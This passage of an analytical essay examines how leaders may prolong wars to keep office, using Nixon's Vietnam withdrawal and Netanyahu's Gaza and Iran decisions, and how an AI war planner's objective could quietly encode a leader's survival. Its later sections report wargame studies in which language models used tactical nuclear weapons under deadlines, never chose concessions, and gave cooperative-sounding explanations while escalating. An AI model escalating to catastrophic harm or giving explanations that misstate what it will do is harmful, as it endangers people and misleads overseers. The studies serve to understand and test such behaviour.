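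| Timing | Policy shifts as a vote or a court date approaches, although nothing has changed in the war | A leader about to lose office may doubt that her successor will act |
| Consistency | The hard line appeared only after she was in danger | The war itself may have changed her mind |

None of these is decisive alone. Each counts for as much as it is likelier to appear when survival drives the decision ($S$) than when it doesn't ($N$). If $E$ is a piece of evidence, then

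$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid N)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(N)}$$

Suppose an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to be protecting herself or sincerely serving the national interest, then learns that she pushed for an attack just before she was due to leave office. If 60% of self-protecting leaders would do that but only 20% of sincere ones would, there is now a 75% chance that political survival drove her. If 50% of sincere leaders would do it, because they also tend to hurry before a handover, the chance is only about 55%. The timing can therefore be strong evidence of her motive or almost worthless, depending on how often sincere leaders would do the same.

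### Nixon and the 1972 election

When Richard Nixon became US president in January 1969, more than half a million American troops were in Vietnam. Democratic presidents had sent them, so he wasn't a culpable leader in Croco's sense. He brought the troops home in stages while South Vietnam's army took over the fighting. About 335,000 remained at the end of 1970, 157,000 a year later and 24,000 at the end of 1972.

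On 15 December 1970 Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon had a "big peace plan" for the following year and that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, opposed it. Kissinger thought the bad effects of a pullout in 1971 could appear well before the presidential election of November 1972. He preferred to leave in the autumn of 1972, when any bad results would come "too late to affect the election". Six days later Haldeman recorded Kissinger's argument for promising to withdraw combat troops by the end of 1972 instead of 1971, "so that we won't have to deliver finally until after the elections". Nixon "seemed to agree in general" and asked Kissinger to work up plans.

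The White House tapes, which begin in February 1971, contain similar conversations. That March, Kissinger told Nixon that they couldn't have South Vietnam "knocked over" before the election, and Nixon agreed. On 3 August 1972 Nixon said that South Vietnam could probably never survive anyway. Kissinger replied that they needed a formula to hold things together for a year or two. If they settled in October, he said, nobody would care by January 1974.

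Ken Hughes, who studied Nixon's White House tapes at the University of Virginia, argues in *Fatal Politics* (2015) that Nixon prolonged the Vietnam War so that South Vietnam wouldn't fall before the 1972 election, and then accepted terms he expected to fail. The historian Jeffrey Kimball also concludes that the White House came to aim for a "decent interval" between the American departure and a South Vietnamese defeat. Kissinger used that phrase in a handwritten note on his papers for his secret trip to China in July 1971.

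Other historians accept that the two men said these things but give them less weight. Larry Berman, in *No Peace, No Honor* (2001), argues that Nixon expected North Vietnam to violate the peace agreement and planned to respond by bombing for as long as necessary, but the Watergate scandal weakened him. On this reading, he never meant to abandon the South after the election. Johannes Kadura, in *The War after the War* (2016), thinks Nixon and Kissinger pursued two plans at once, hoping that South Vietnam would survive and preparing to blame others if it didn't. Both men later maintained that South Vietnam could have survived if Congress had not banned further American bombing from August 1973.

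The diary is strong evidence that the election came up in discussions of the withdrawal date. It is weaker evidence of why Nixon chose the date, because the electoral argument is Kissinger's and Haldeman reports Nixon's agreement second-hand. Kissinger may have had strategic reasons for delay and picked the argument he thought would persuade a politician. Even so, he evidently expected it to work on Nixon. The first entry also records that Nixon, whose job was at stake, wanted to move sooner than Kissinger did.

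The other tests help less. Professional advice was divided, since Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to withdraw faster and the generals wanted to go more slowly. Nixon had also been a hawk on Vietnam long before the war could threaten his hold on office. As for timing, the last American ground combat battalion left in August 1972, before the election. In October Kissinger and the North Vietnamese agreed a draft peace, which South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected. Nixon did not force it on him, as a president desperate for votes might have. That restraint does not show that Nixon was ignoring the election, because he was far ahead in the polls and worried that a hurried deal would look like an election trick. He signed a very similar agreement in January 1973, after bombing North Vietnam heavily in December.

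The records make it likely that the election influenced the pace of withdrawal, but they don't show how much sooner the Americans would have left without it. If the alternative was to finish withdrawing by the end of 1971, the delay was about a year, in which 759 American servicemen died. Vietnamese deaths in 1972 were many times higher, but North and South would probably have kept fighting after an earlier American exit.

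Nixon wasn't gambling for resurrection either, because he wasn't betting on a recovery. On the August tape, he thinks South Vietnam will probably lose. Delay alone would help him, since a defeat after the vote couldn't cost him the election. A leader can therefore have a personal reason to prolong a war even when she sees no chance of winning it.

### Netanyahu and the Gaza truce

Benjamin Netanyahu was Israel's prime minister when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. That makes him a culpable leader in Croco's sense, a term that does not imply guilt. His coalition held 64 of the 120 seats in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Two far-right parties, led by Bezalel Smotrich and Itamar Ben-Gvir, could each end its majority by leaving, and both opposed a truce that left Hamas standing.

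Netanyahu was also on trial. Prosecutors indicted him in 2019 for bribery, fraud and breach of trust in three cases, and he denies all the charges, according to *Israeli judges recommend prosecutors drop one bribery case against Netanyahu* (2026). The threat this posed to him is easy to overstate, because the judges had already raised doubts about the bribery charge in June 2023, four months before the war, according to World Israel News' *COURTROOM DRAMA* (2026). On 25 November 2026 they made a nonbinding recommendation that prosecutors drop that case and reconsider a second.

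The most detailed account of Netanyahu's motives is *How Netanyahu Prolonged the War in Gaza to Stay in Power*, by Patrick Kingsley, Ronen Bergman and Natan Odenheimer in the New York Times Magazine in July 2025. They interviewed more than 110 officials in Israel, the United States and the Arab world. They report that in April 2024 Netanyahu was ready to propose a six-week truce in which Hamas would free more than 30 hostages and the two sides would negotiate a permanent ceasefire. At a cabinet meeting, Smotrich said he had heard rumours of such a plan and that the government would be finished if Netanyahu brought it forward. Netanyahu denied the plan existed, then whispered to his security advisers not to present it. His office said the article defamed Israel and its prime minister.

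If the account is accurate, this is stronger evidence of motive than a convenient date, because the threat and the change of course came minutes apart and nothing in the war had changed in between. But the meeting alone can't explain why the fighting went on until January 2025. Hamas might have refused the proposal, and within weeks Israel made Hamas another offer, which the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, called extraordinarily generous.

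Netanyahu's clearest refusal to follow professional advice came that August, over the Philadelphi corridor, Gaza's border with Egypt. Hamas wanted Israeli troops out as part of a deal. The defence minister, Yoav Gallant, and the security chiefs thought the army could leave and return if necessary. The security cabinet voted eight to one to stay, with only Gallant against, and Netanyahu dismissed him in November. Netanyahu had made a standard commitment argument, one that a prime minister with no coalition to protect could also have made. Hamas would rearm through the corridor, he said, and foreign pressure would stop Israel from going back in.

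Ben-Gvir said in January 2025 that his party had repeatedly used its political power to block a deal. He had an interest in claiming credit, and his party did have power. Yet Netanyahu accepted a ceasefire that month even though Ben-Gvir resigned over it. Israel resumed its attacks on 18 March, Ben-Gvir rejoined the government, and a week later the Knesset passed a budget whose failure would have forced an election. In October 2025 Netanyahu accepted Donald Trump's ceasefire plan over his coalition partners' objections.

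The threat from Netanyahu's coalition partners probably delayed or hardened some Israeli offers, but it didn't make him refuse every deal. How many months this added to the war depends on what Hamas would have accepted at each point, and Blinken, among others, blamed Hamas for rejecting deals it should have taken. Yeni Şafak's *Eisenkot rejects Netanyahu’s offer to join coalition under him* reports the latest accusation, in which Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, says Netanyahu delayed the entry of an international force into Gaza for months for political reasons. Eisenkot is Netanyahu's main rival and was trying to replace him when he said it.

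### Netanyahu and Iran

Israel and the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, and an agreement reached in June quickly broke down. The Associated Press article *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week* (2026) describes sporadic exchanges of fire since then, so Israel has had to decide whether to return to full-scale war.

Ynet's *Netanyahu sought Iran strike ahead of elections, IDF chief resisted, report says* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that Netanyahu pushed for a strike on Iran in the weeks before the election of 27 October. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, feared that even a small operation could provoke an Iranian attack on Israel during the vote. Israel's Channel 12 reported that Zamir demanded signed legal authorisation before he would act, which would create a record of who gave the order.

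Netanyahu's coalition then lost its majority. His bloc won 53 seats, Eisenkot's 48 and the Arab parties 19, according to Infokava's *Netanyahu backed off striking Iran after failing to get Trump's support*. He stayed on as caretaker, and Reuters' *Netanyahu set to remain caretaker after inconclusive Israeli election* (2026) explains that the legal limits on a caretaker government don't entirely prevent it from attacking Iran.

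In November Netanyahu spent weeks seeking Trump's approval for a strike, and Israel came "a step away" from launching one, a regional security official told Associated Press. He was ready to attack alone if the United States would help defend Israel against the counterattack. Associated Press adds that another round of fighting could help him form an emergency government and stay in office, but that possible benefit does not establish why he wanted a war. On 29 November he asked Eisenkot to agree to immediate action. Eisenkot answered that the intelligence did not justify an urgent strike, according to Ynet's Hebrew-language *Netanyahu asked to attack alone this week*. Netanyahu reportedly told him at the same meeting that he would step down only after he "finishes the job" in Iran, according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week*.

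Netanyahu's office called the Associated Press report "fake news" and the accounts of his talk with Eisenkot completely false. But the case for taking his stated reasons seriously rests on his record, which passes the consistency test better than almost any other leader's. He has described Iran as an existential threat for decades and fought the 2015 nuclear agreement long before he faced charges. He also hasn't always chosen the hardest option. After Iran fired about 350 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, he picked the most limited response while Eisenkot urged a far broader one, according to a Maariv report repeated in The Yeshiva World's *CABINET REVELATION*.

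Parts of the security establishment also agree with him about the danger. Senior officers told the New York Times that Israel would have to strike Iran again sooner or later, but they were divided over doing so now, according to Ynet's Hebrew-language *Netanyahu made sure the army and Mossad were ready*. Israeli officials argue that strikes are necessary to stop Iran from using chemical weapons. Iran also threatens shipping. *Israel presses Trump to renew major strikes on Iran* (Rosenberg, 2026) cites US officials who say that Iran hit at least 15 commercial vessels in the second half of November.

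Even the timing has an innocent explanation, because a sincere hawk who expects a more cautious successor has good reason to hurry. JNS's *Netanyahu offers Eisenkot first turn as prime minister in unity government* (2026) reports that on 28 November Netanyahu offered to let Eisenkot serve first as prime minister in a unity government, citing an "existential danger" and the risk of a government "that lacks the ability to confront it". Netanyahu would have given up less than the offer suggests, though, because he would have become alternate prime minister, a post that Israeli law lets an indicted politician hold.

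His trial also fits the survival reading poorly. On 25 November the judges said a conviction on the main charge was unlikely, yet by the accounts above he was still pressing for a strike days later. If he had been acting out of fear of prison, he should have pressed less hard after that. But he had other reasons to fear losing office. Opposition lawmakers were advancing a bill to bar anyone under indictment from running for prime minister, which he called "a tool for political elimination", according to JNS's *Netanyahu calls for unity after ‘terrible suffering’ caused by corruption trial* (2026). Likud, his party, was also resisting a state commission of inquiry into the failures of 7 October.

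His case is weakest on urgency. Ynet's *Israel warns US that Iran may use chemical weapons* (2026) reports that Israeli intelligence on Iran's chemical weapons divided American officials, some of whom suspected that he was trying to draw Trump back into war, and that Israel made no special preparations at home. A government that expected a chemical attack on its own cities within weeks would normally prepare for one, although the warning concerned Iran's regional adversaries in general.

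Many of the people who doubt him have stakes of their own. Eisenkot feared that a war would delay his government, and American officials were dealing with midterm losses that the war had helped cause. Nearly all the sources are anonymous. Gayil Talshir, a political scientist at Hebrew University, warned of a "political war" with Iran in Gulf News' *Is Netanyahu losing power?*, but she was judging his character and had no private record to rely on. Zamir is the most useful witness because he had access to the intelligence and risked his job by objecting. But he objected to a strike around the election, and his reported reasons don't settle whether a later one would be justified.

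The public evidence is therefore fairly good that Netanyahu sought a strike and that a strike would have improved his chances of staying in office, but it doesn't establish that he sought one for that reason. No diary or recording of the kind that exists for Nixon has become public, and his long-standing views would lead him to the same policy.

Naharnet's *Eisenkot on cusp of new Israel government after torpedo attempt backfires* (2026) reports that by 4 December Eisenkot was close to forming a government and Trump had not given way on a strike. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026) reports that Netanyahu had by then offered a state inquiry into 7 October, and that Eisenkot said he might seek a vote on an emergency government or call new elections if coalition talks fell short. If Eisenkot takes office, he will see the same intelligence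 as Netanyahu but won't need a war to keep his job. If he then decided to strike within a few months, Netanyahu's urgency would look more sincere.

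## What an AI planner would optimise

Someone has to give an AI planner its objective, whereas a leader can keep her reasons to herself. The designers could write down a measure of the state's interest, follow the leader's instructions, infer her preferences from her past decisions, or use terms that a war cabinet or legislature has set.

In the losing war from the earlier example, the chance of recovery is 0.2 and the leader's $s$ is 0. If she fights on, the state can expect 22 instead of 40, a loss of 18 points. Economists call this gap *agency loss*, which *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines as the distance between the best outcome for the principal and the one the agent achieves. The numbers here and below are illustrative and don't come from any real war.

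| Objective | What goes in | Advice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Written measure of state interest | Officials' list of what counts, and how much | Settle |
| Leader's instructions | What she or her staff ask for | Settle if she asks for the best result for the country, fight on if she asks for the best chance of keeping office |
| Preferences inferred from past decisions | The record of what she chose before | Fight on, if she fought on before |
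| Terms fixed by a cabinet or legislature | The least the country will accept | Settle if that minimum is 40 or lower, otherwise fight on |

### A written measure of state interest

Military planners already have a vocabulary for ranking national interests. In *Determining Political Objectives*, Vego (2025), who teaches at the US Naval War College, describes how officials should assess a strategic situation, identify national interests and sort them into vital, major and peripheral ones. Losing a vital interest, such as territorial integrity, prosperity or the national way of life, would do serious or even fatal harm to the nation. Vego calls the three-way distinction arbitrary and accepts that the line between vital and major can blur. He also thinks the final list of objectives should not reflect one leader's view, though he says it sometimes does, especially in dictatorships.

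A planner can't maximise a list like that until someone decides how many lives a border district is worth and how many years ahead to count. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which has AI models play out nuclear crises, uses a single "territory" score that also stands for influence, credibility, access to resources and alliance commitments. One side's gain is always the other's loss. That is reasonable in a game that needs a winner, but a planner with only that score would ignore the cost of fighting, which gave Fearon's two governments something to bargain over. Without the cost of 10, fighting on in the example looks worth 32 instead of 22. The planner would then advise fighting on whenever the chance of recovery was above one in three, when the right threshold is one in two.

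Officials can do more damage by classing a province as vital than by putting the wrong value on it. If the planner must then maximise the chance of keeping the province, a settlement that gives it up scores 0, while fighting on might score 0.2. If the leader's chances of survival are also 0 and 0.2, the planner takes the same gamble she would, although nobody put her survival into the objective. Vego writes that when vital interests are at stake there is usually no choice but to fight to the finish. This makes sense for a country that may cease to exist, but much less for one that may lose a province. Putting a finite value on the province would solve the problem, but an official would then have to defend that value in public.

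### The leader's instructions

A planner that follows instructions doesn't need a definition of the state's interest, but somebody still has to tell it clearly what they want. The US Army is testing a battlefield planning tool called COA-GPT ("COA" means "course of action"). Its program manager, Amar Marathe, regards clearly communicating intent to machines as a major scientific hurdle, according to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

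Ending a war adds a political difficulty, because leaders may not want to state their objectives clearly. Vego notes that politicians often refuse to put ideas on paper in case opponents use them against them when things go wrong. After China entered the Korean War in October 1950, General Douglas MacArthur complained of a "vacuum" of policy decisions. In 1990 General Colin Powell insisted on knowing the political objectives before developing military options against Iraq. A general can refuse to plan without an objective, but a language model will probably produce a plan anyway and fill the gap with whatever objective its training makes likely.

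*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI models run rival nations. The prompt makes each model its nation's "decision authority" and instructs it to consider the nation's objectives as given in a briefing, so whoever writes the briefing sets the objective. The prompt refers to the nation, not its leader, but a real briefing in that format could easily present a leader's aims as the nation's.

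A planner with clear instructions recommends the option that best meets them. If the leader asks for the best result for the country, it compares 40 for settling with 22 for fighting and advises her to settle. If she asks for the best chance of keeping office, it compares 0 for settling with 0.2 for fighting and advises her to fight. She is unlikely to put the second request in writing, but she can avoid advice to settle by asking for the best plan to hold the province until spring, which leaves settlement out of the options. The planner's advice on how to hold the province may be excellent, and a reviewer who checked only its ranking of the options would find nothing wrong.

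### Giving survival a weight

Most leaders care about both their country and their own future. A planner could reflect this by putting a weight $w$ on the leader's survival and $1 - w$ on the state's result, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two options then score

$$\text{settle: } 0.40(1-w) \qquad \text{fight on: } 0.22(1-w) + 0.2w$$

The scores are equal when $0.18(1-w) = 0.2w$, or when $w$ is about 0.47. The planner advises settling below that value and fighting on above it.

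The leader's survival could have almost half the weight here without changing the advice, but that limit depends on the state of the war. If the chance of recovery were 0.4, fighting on would be worth 34 to the state, and a weight of about 0.13 would be enough to reverse the advice. The closer the two options are in value to the country, the less weight on survival it takes to reverse the advice. If a safe exit raises $s$ above the chance of recovery, the leader gains from settling too, and no weight on her survival makes the planner recommend fighting.

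The effect of the weight also depends on the scale used to score outcomes. The outcomes in the example run from 10 (disaster, after the cost of fighting) to 70 (recovery). If the planner's designers set those as 0 and 1, settling scores 0.5 and fighting on 0.2 for the state, and the advice switches from settling to fighting at a $w$ of 0.6. If they use a scale ten times longer than the original, to make room for national destruction and total victory, it switches at about 0.08. An official who chose a weight of 0.3 would therefore be advised to settle on the original scale and the 10-to-70 scale, but to fight on the longer one, given the same facts. Anyone checking how much a planner favours the leader would need to see both the weight and the scale.

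### Preferences inferred from past decisions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys these methods and similar ones in economics. One project used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16–24%. Such methods appeal to a designer who doesn't trust anyone to write down the planner's objective.

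But travellers choose often, and they sit in the traffic themselves. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) states the standard economic assumption that choices reveal preferences, so advice that makes people better off has to be consistent with their past choices. This assumption makes sense for someone investing her own savings, but it is much less safe in a war, where a leader makes the choices and other people suffer most of the harm.

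Suppose a system observes the leader in the example reject the settlement and fight on, and it has correctly estimated that fighting on is worth 22 to the state. If it assumes that she serves the state, it must conclude that the settlement is worth less than 22 to the state, when it is really worth 40. It has mistaken her fear of punishment for evidence that the terms are bad for the state, so it would advise a successor to reject them even if the successor could safely accept them. The system would also undervalue the settlement if a loyal leader fought on because she overestimated the chance of recovery and the system assumed that she shared its estimate.

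More data can make the error worse. Many methods allow for random mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always. A common formula is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{fight})}{P(\text{settle})} = \beta\,(V_{\text{fight}} - V_{\text{settle}})$$

where $V$ is the value of each option and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose the leader rejects the same offer for 24 months and accepts it in the 25th, and the system treats each month as a fresh choice. The odds are 24 to 1, and their logarithm is about 3.2. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 per point, fighting on must be about 32 points better than settling, which puts the settlement at about −10. The system now rates it below the 10 points that a disaster would leave. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, warn that repeated mistakes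 mislead methods of this kind, because people often err in a consistent direction and not at random.

Rawat and Rust explain that a model built on a wrong assumption can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change. In the example, the leader's refusal fits two explanations: either the settlement is worth less than 22 to the country, or it is worth 40 and she values keeping office as much as 100 points of national gain. If a neutral country offered her a safe retirement that raised $s$ to 0.5, the second explanation predicts that she would settle, because settling would be worth 40 + 50 = 90 to her and fighting on 22 + 20 = 42. The first predicts that she would still refuse. A planner that had learned the first explanation would therefore advise mediators against making the offer, even though it could end the war.

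Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify what they value, up to a constant. For a leader, this would mean seeing her face similar decisions both when her office was at risk and when it was safe. Few leaders fight enough wars for that. The proof also assumes that the observer knows how the person turns goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without this knowledge any goal is compatible with any behaviour, however many situations the observer sees. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because a leader who wants the best for her country and pursues it sensibly would behave the same as one who wants to ruin it but always does the opposite of what would achieve that, and the two explanations are about equally simple. The observer needs something besides her behaviour to rule out the second, such as an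 assumption about what people generally want.

Recent work hasn't removed the need to assume how people err. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes the choice as either assuming this or learning it from data. Learning it would require past cases in which someone already knows what the leader wanted, and historians still disagree about what Nixon wanted, even with his tapes.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the learner's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can identify the best action but not reliably how much better it is than the others. It can recover these differences if it also assumes that the learner's choices converge on a particular pattern of random error. A planner for ending a war needs them to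 judge whether a leader who refused an offer of 40 would accept 45. These results concern the learner's own goals, so if a leader is learning how to stay in office, the observer will learn that goal.

Other researchers try to match a decision-maker's character instead of her goals. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supports such work through its In the Moment project, which funded *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025). *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduces emergency medicine scenarios that test whether a model can follow a given level of a trait such as risk aversion. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a model treats a thief because he has the worse injuries, but when prompted to give weight to moral desert, it treats the person who tried to stop him. A character profile could mislead a war planner, because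 Goemans and Fey's losing leaders gamble even though they have no taste for risk. A profile built from such a leader's wartime decisions would describe her as a risk-taker, and the planner would keep recommending gambles after she was safe.

### Terms fixed by a cabinet or legislature

A war cabinet or legislature can take this choice away from the leader by setting the minimum terms the country will accept. If the minimum is 35, the planner recommends accepting an offer of 40, whatever happens to the leader. The planner doesn't need to model her motives, and anyone who knows the minimum can check its advice.

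But the minimum can go out of date. Suppose the legislature voted when the chance of recovery was 0.7. Fighting on was then worth 52, so a minimum of 50 was sensible. Once the chance has fallen to 0.2, the planner will still reject an offer worth 40 in favour of a war worth 22. Vego's account of Korea shows how this can happen. The United States had widened its aim from defending South Korea to eliminating the North Korean regime, and confusion in the government kept that aim in place until May 1951, months after China's intervention had changed the war. The legislature could avoid this by telling the planner to accept anything worth more than fighting on, but then somebody has to value both options, which again requires the written measure.

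A known minimum also helps the enemy, which has little reason to offer 40 if it learns that the country will accept 35. A cabinet may be able to keep the figure secret, but a legislature that debates it probably can't.

Precise terms can also weaken the leader's own position. According to Vego, leaders have to achieve narrowly stated objectives in full or risk serious political damage, while broad objectives let them compromise without losing face or domestic support. A planner needs terms precise enough to score. If the legislature publishes such terms, any lesser settlement becomes a visible failure, which lowers the leader's $s$ and gives her more reason to keep fighting.

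The members may also have their own stakes. Ministers who entered the war with the leader may share the blame for a bad peace, and the German elites of 1917 feared a modest settlement as much as the emperor did. Opposition legislators may instead gain from a peace they can blame on her. Spreading the decision over more people reduces the influence of the leader's fear only if the others don't share it.

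### Survival under another name

Any of these objectives can include the leader's survival without mentioning it, for example through a goal such as "domestic support". A government has reason to care about public support, since an unpopular war is harder to sustain. But support for the war is easily confused with support for the leader, and a planner that scores her approval rating is measuring her hold on office.

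A model can also take on this goal without being told to. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) addressed language models as a country's leader and asked how willing they would be to order an invasion. Raising domestic support from 25% to 65% increased GPT-4o-mini's willingness by about 26 points on a 100-point scale, while heavy losses among the country's own troops reduced it by about 8. The prompt didn't specify how much public support should matter. The study tested older models on starting a war, so its figures don't show how a current planner would weigh ending one.

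"Credibility" is harder to judge, because a country can lose it by making a bad peace. Suppose the objective deducts a fixed number of points for any ending short of recovery. Fighting on avoids the deduction one time in five, so the planner switches to fighting once the deduction passes 90 points. That has the same effect as putting a weight of 0.47 on the leader's survival. If the deduction applies only to concessions the government signs, not to battlefield losses, 18 points are enough to make the planner switch.

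A disaster would normally damage the state's credibility more than a modest settlement would. Deducting 10 points for the settlement and 30 for a disaster leaves settling worth 30 and fighting on worth −2, so concern for credibility now strengthens the case for peace. Deducting the same amount for both outcomes looks more like the leader's own position, since she expects the same punishment either way. The resemblance is a clue but not proof, because allies might sincerely treat any concession as a sign that the country will abandon them.

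A constraint of "no visible concession" rules out any settlement whose concessions everyone can see. It doesn't always prolong a war or crisis, because a planner can look for a deal that hides the concession. In 1962 John F. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. Secrecy protected him at home and helped him reassure allies, so the constraint served both his political survival and the state's interest.

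A deadline can bring in survival even when every other part of the objective is sound. Suppose the country now holds territory worth 50, an election is a few months away, and the planner scores only the position on election day. There is one chance in four that the war will end by then, with the usual odds of recovery or disaster. Otherwise the army still holds its ground. The score for fighting on is

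$$0.25 \times 32 + 0.75 \times 50 - 2.5 = 43$$

where 32 is the average result of a finished war before costs, and 2.5 is a quarter of the cost of fighting. The planner recommends fighting on, since 43 beats 40, although the state can still expect only 22 once the war is over. It has pushed most of the likely defeat past the election, much as Kissinger proposed to do in Vietnam.

A deadline can have a legitimate reason, such as winter arriving or an ally's funding running out. Extending the deadline by a year would show how much the advice depends on it. In the example, any deadline late enough to include the end of the war would reverse the recommendation.

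## How language models respond to assigned objectives

A planner's objective shapes its advice only if the planner follows it. In 2026 several researchers had language models play states or leaders in simulated crises, and the models often acted on the goals in their prompts. But models with identical goals sometimes behaved very differently, and changing the role, the time horizon or a single sentence in the prompt could also alter their choices.

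### Same payoffs, different choices

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two copies of a model play a repeated game. In each period, each copy chose to attack or do nothing without knowing what the other would choose, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst, without giving them numbers: attacking a passive opponent, peace, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacked. Chupilkin varied the conditions one at a time, letting the copies send public messages, adding a third player, or telling the players that the game would last exactly ten periods. Each model played 20 games under each condition, 320 in all. The table gives the share that ended in war.

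| Condition | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |
| Three players | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
| Known last period | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Given the same ranking of outcomes, GPT-5 went to war in 19 of 20 baseline games and Sonnet in none. One reason is that the prompt doesn't specify whether the benefits of peace add up over time. GPT-5 reasoned that attacking would protect it from the worst outcome, while Sonnet counted peace as "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" that an attack would cut off. Both are reasonable readings of an incomplete objective. A vaguer goal, such as "protect national security", would make the result depend even more on which model is used.

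These differences disappeared when the players knew which period would be the last. All 80 of those games led to war, 60 of them in the first period. In the final period, attacking is better whatever the other player does. Both players can foresee this, so restraint in the ninth period brings no benefit in the tenth, and the same reasoning works backwards to the first. The games ran for at most ten periods under every condition, so only the players' knowledge had changed.

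A leader about to leave office also has a last period, although her country doesn't. A planner that counted only what happens before she leaves would give no weight to the later benefits of restraint, such as an enemy more willing to trust the next agreement. It might then recommend an attack that a planner with a longer horizon would reject. This is only an inference from Chupilkin's game, which has no leader, term of office or settlement to sign, and which he says leaves out domestic political constraints. The game also ends for both players at once, whereas an enemy facing a departing leader can wait for her successor. And a leader with no future in office to protect might feel freer to make peace.

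### Goals that rule out a settlement

*AI Arms and Influence* had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, they had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of actions. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

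A model that never conceded may simply have been following its goal, because the rules gave a losing player little reason to concede. The side that chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory. A large enough lead won the game outright, and otherwise the side with more territory at the end won. The territory score ignored losses from fighting, as noted earlier, so no deal could have benefited both sides. Several of the briefings also warned that the country would lose its allies or its standing if it backed down. So we can't infer from this result what the same model would advise if settling were clearly better for its country than fighting on.

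Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it lost all four matches against other models, and its median peak on the escalation scale was 175, below the 450 at which nuclear use begins. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median peak rose to 900. One game with a deadline was a race for mineral deposits in which whoever held more territory after 15 turns would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and used a tactical nuclear weapon, reasoning that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

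This closely resembles gambling for resurrection, except that the model had no private stake in the result. Under the winner-takes-all objective, all defeats counted the same. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the briefing, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that escalation may come from the goals set in a wargame rather than from the models' dispositions. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. When the players set their own aims, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Then League and Dawson told Red to resolve the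 dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

Like the earlier order to hold a province, the new instruction gave Red a goal and also defined any compromise as failure. Red might have played quite differently if told to resolve the dispute with acceptable losses.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the difference could be partly chance. Their game also differed from the one in *AI Arms and Influence* because their players had no set goals at first and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. League and Dawson don't know which of these differences mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of a single model, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately. They also warn that repeating a game many times with the same model measures its habits precisely but doesn't show whether those habits are sound. Researchers need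 to compare the model with something outside it to judge that.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions as groups of students who had represented countries and organisations in four crisis exercises, including one on Taiwan and one on the Arctic. The models matched the students' choices 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Part of that fall occurred because a wildfire exercise with the highest agreement had only one round. Both models and students chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models' explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation, so a reviewer who read only the explanations could easily misjudge what a model would do.

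Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, tried strategy scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and had them respond to one another's moves. He found that even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral towards conflict. He calls this "admittedly anecdotal evidence", and it adds little to the larger studies.

### When the role outweighs the payoffs

A prompt usually gives a model a role as well as a goal, and the two can conflict. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested such conflicts in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, using environmental policy instead of war. Four copies of a model played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured pollution, meaning that if all four players chose to pollute, none could do better by switching alone. The researchers varied whether players received a short description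 of their character's motives and whether they could see the full table of payoffs. They ran each combination five times per scenario with four small open models.

When given the character descriptions, the models almost never reached the polluting outcome, even if they were also given the table. When given the table but not the descriptions, the larger of two Qwen models reached it in 90% of runs and the smaller in 65%. Llama and Mistral models never reached it under any condition.

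The characters made these models more public-spirited than their payoffs encouraged them to be. In a war, a role could make a model more or less public-spirited. A model told it is an embattled president might hold out because that is how embattled presidents behave in the text it learned from, even if its stated objective is the country's welfare.

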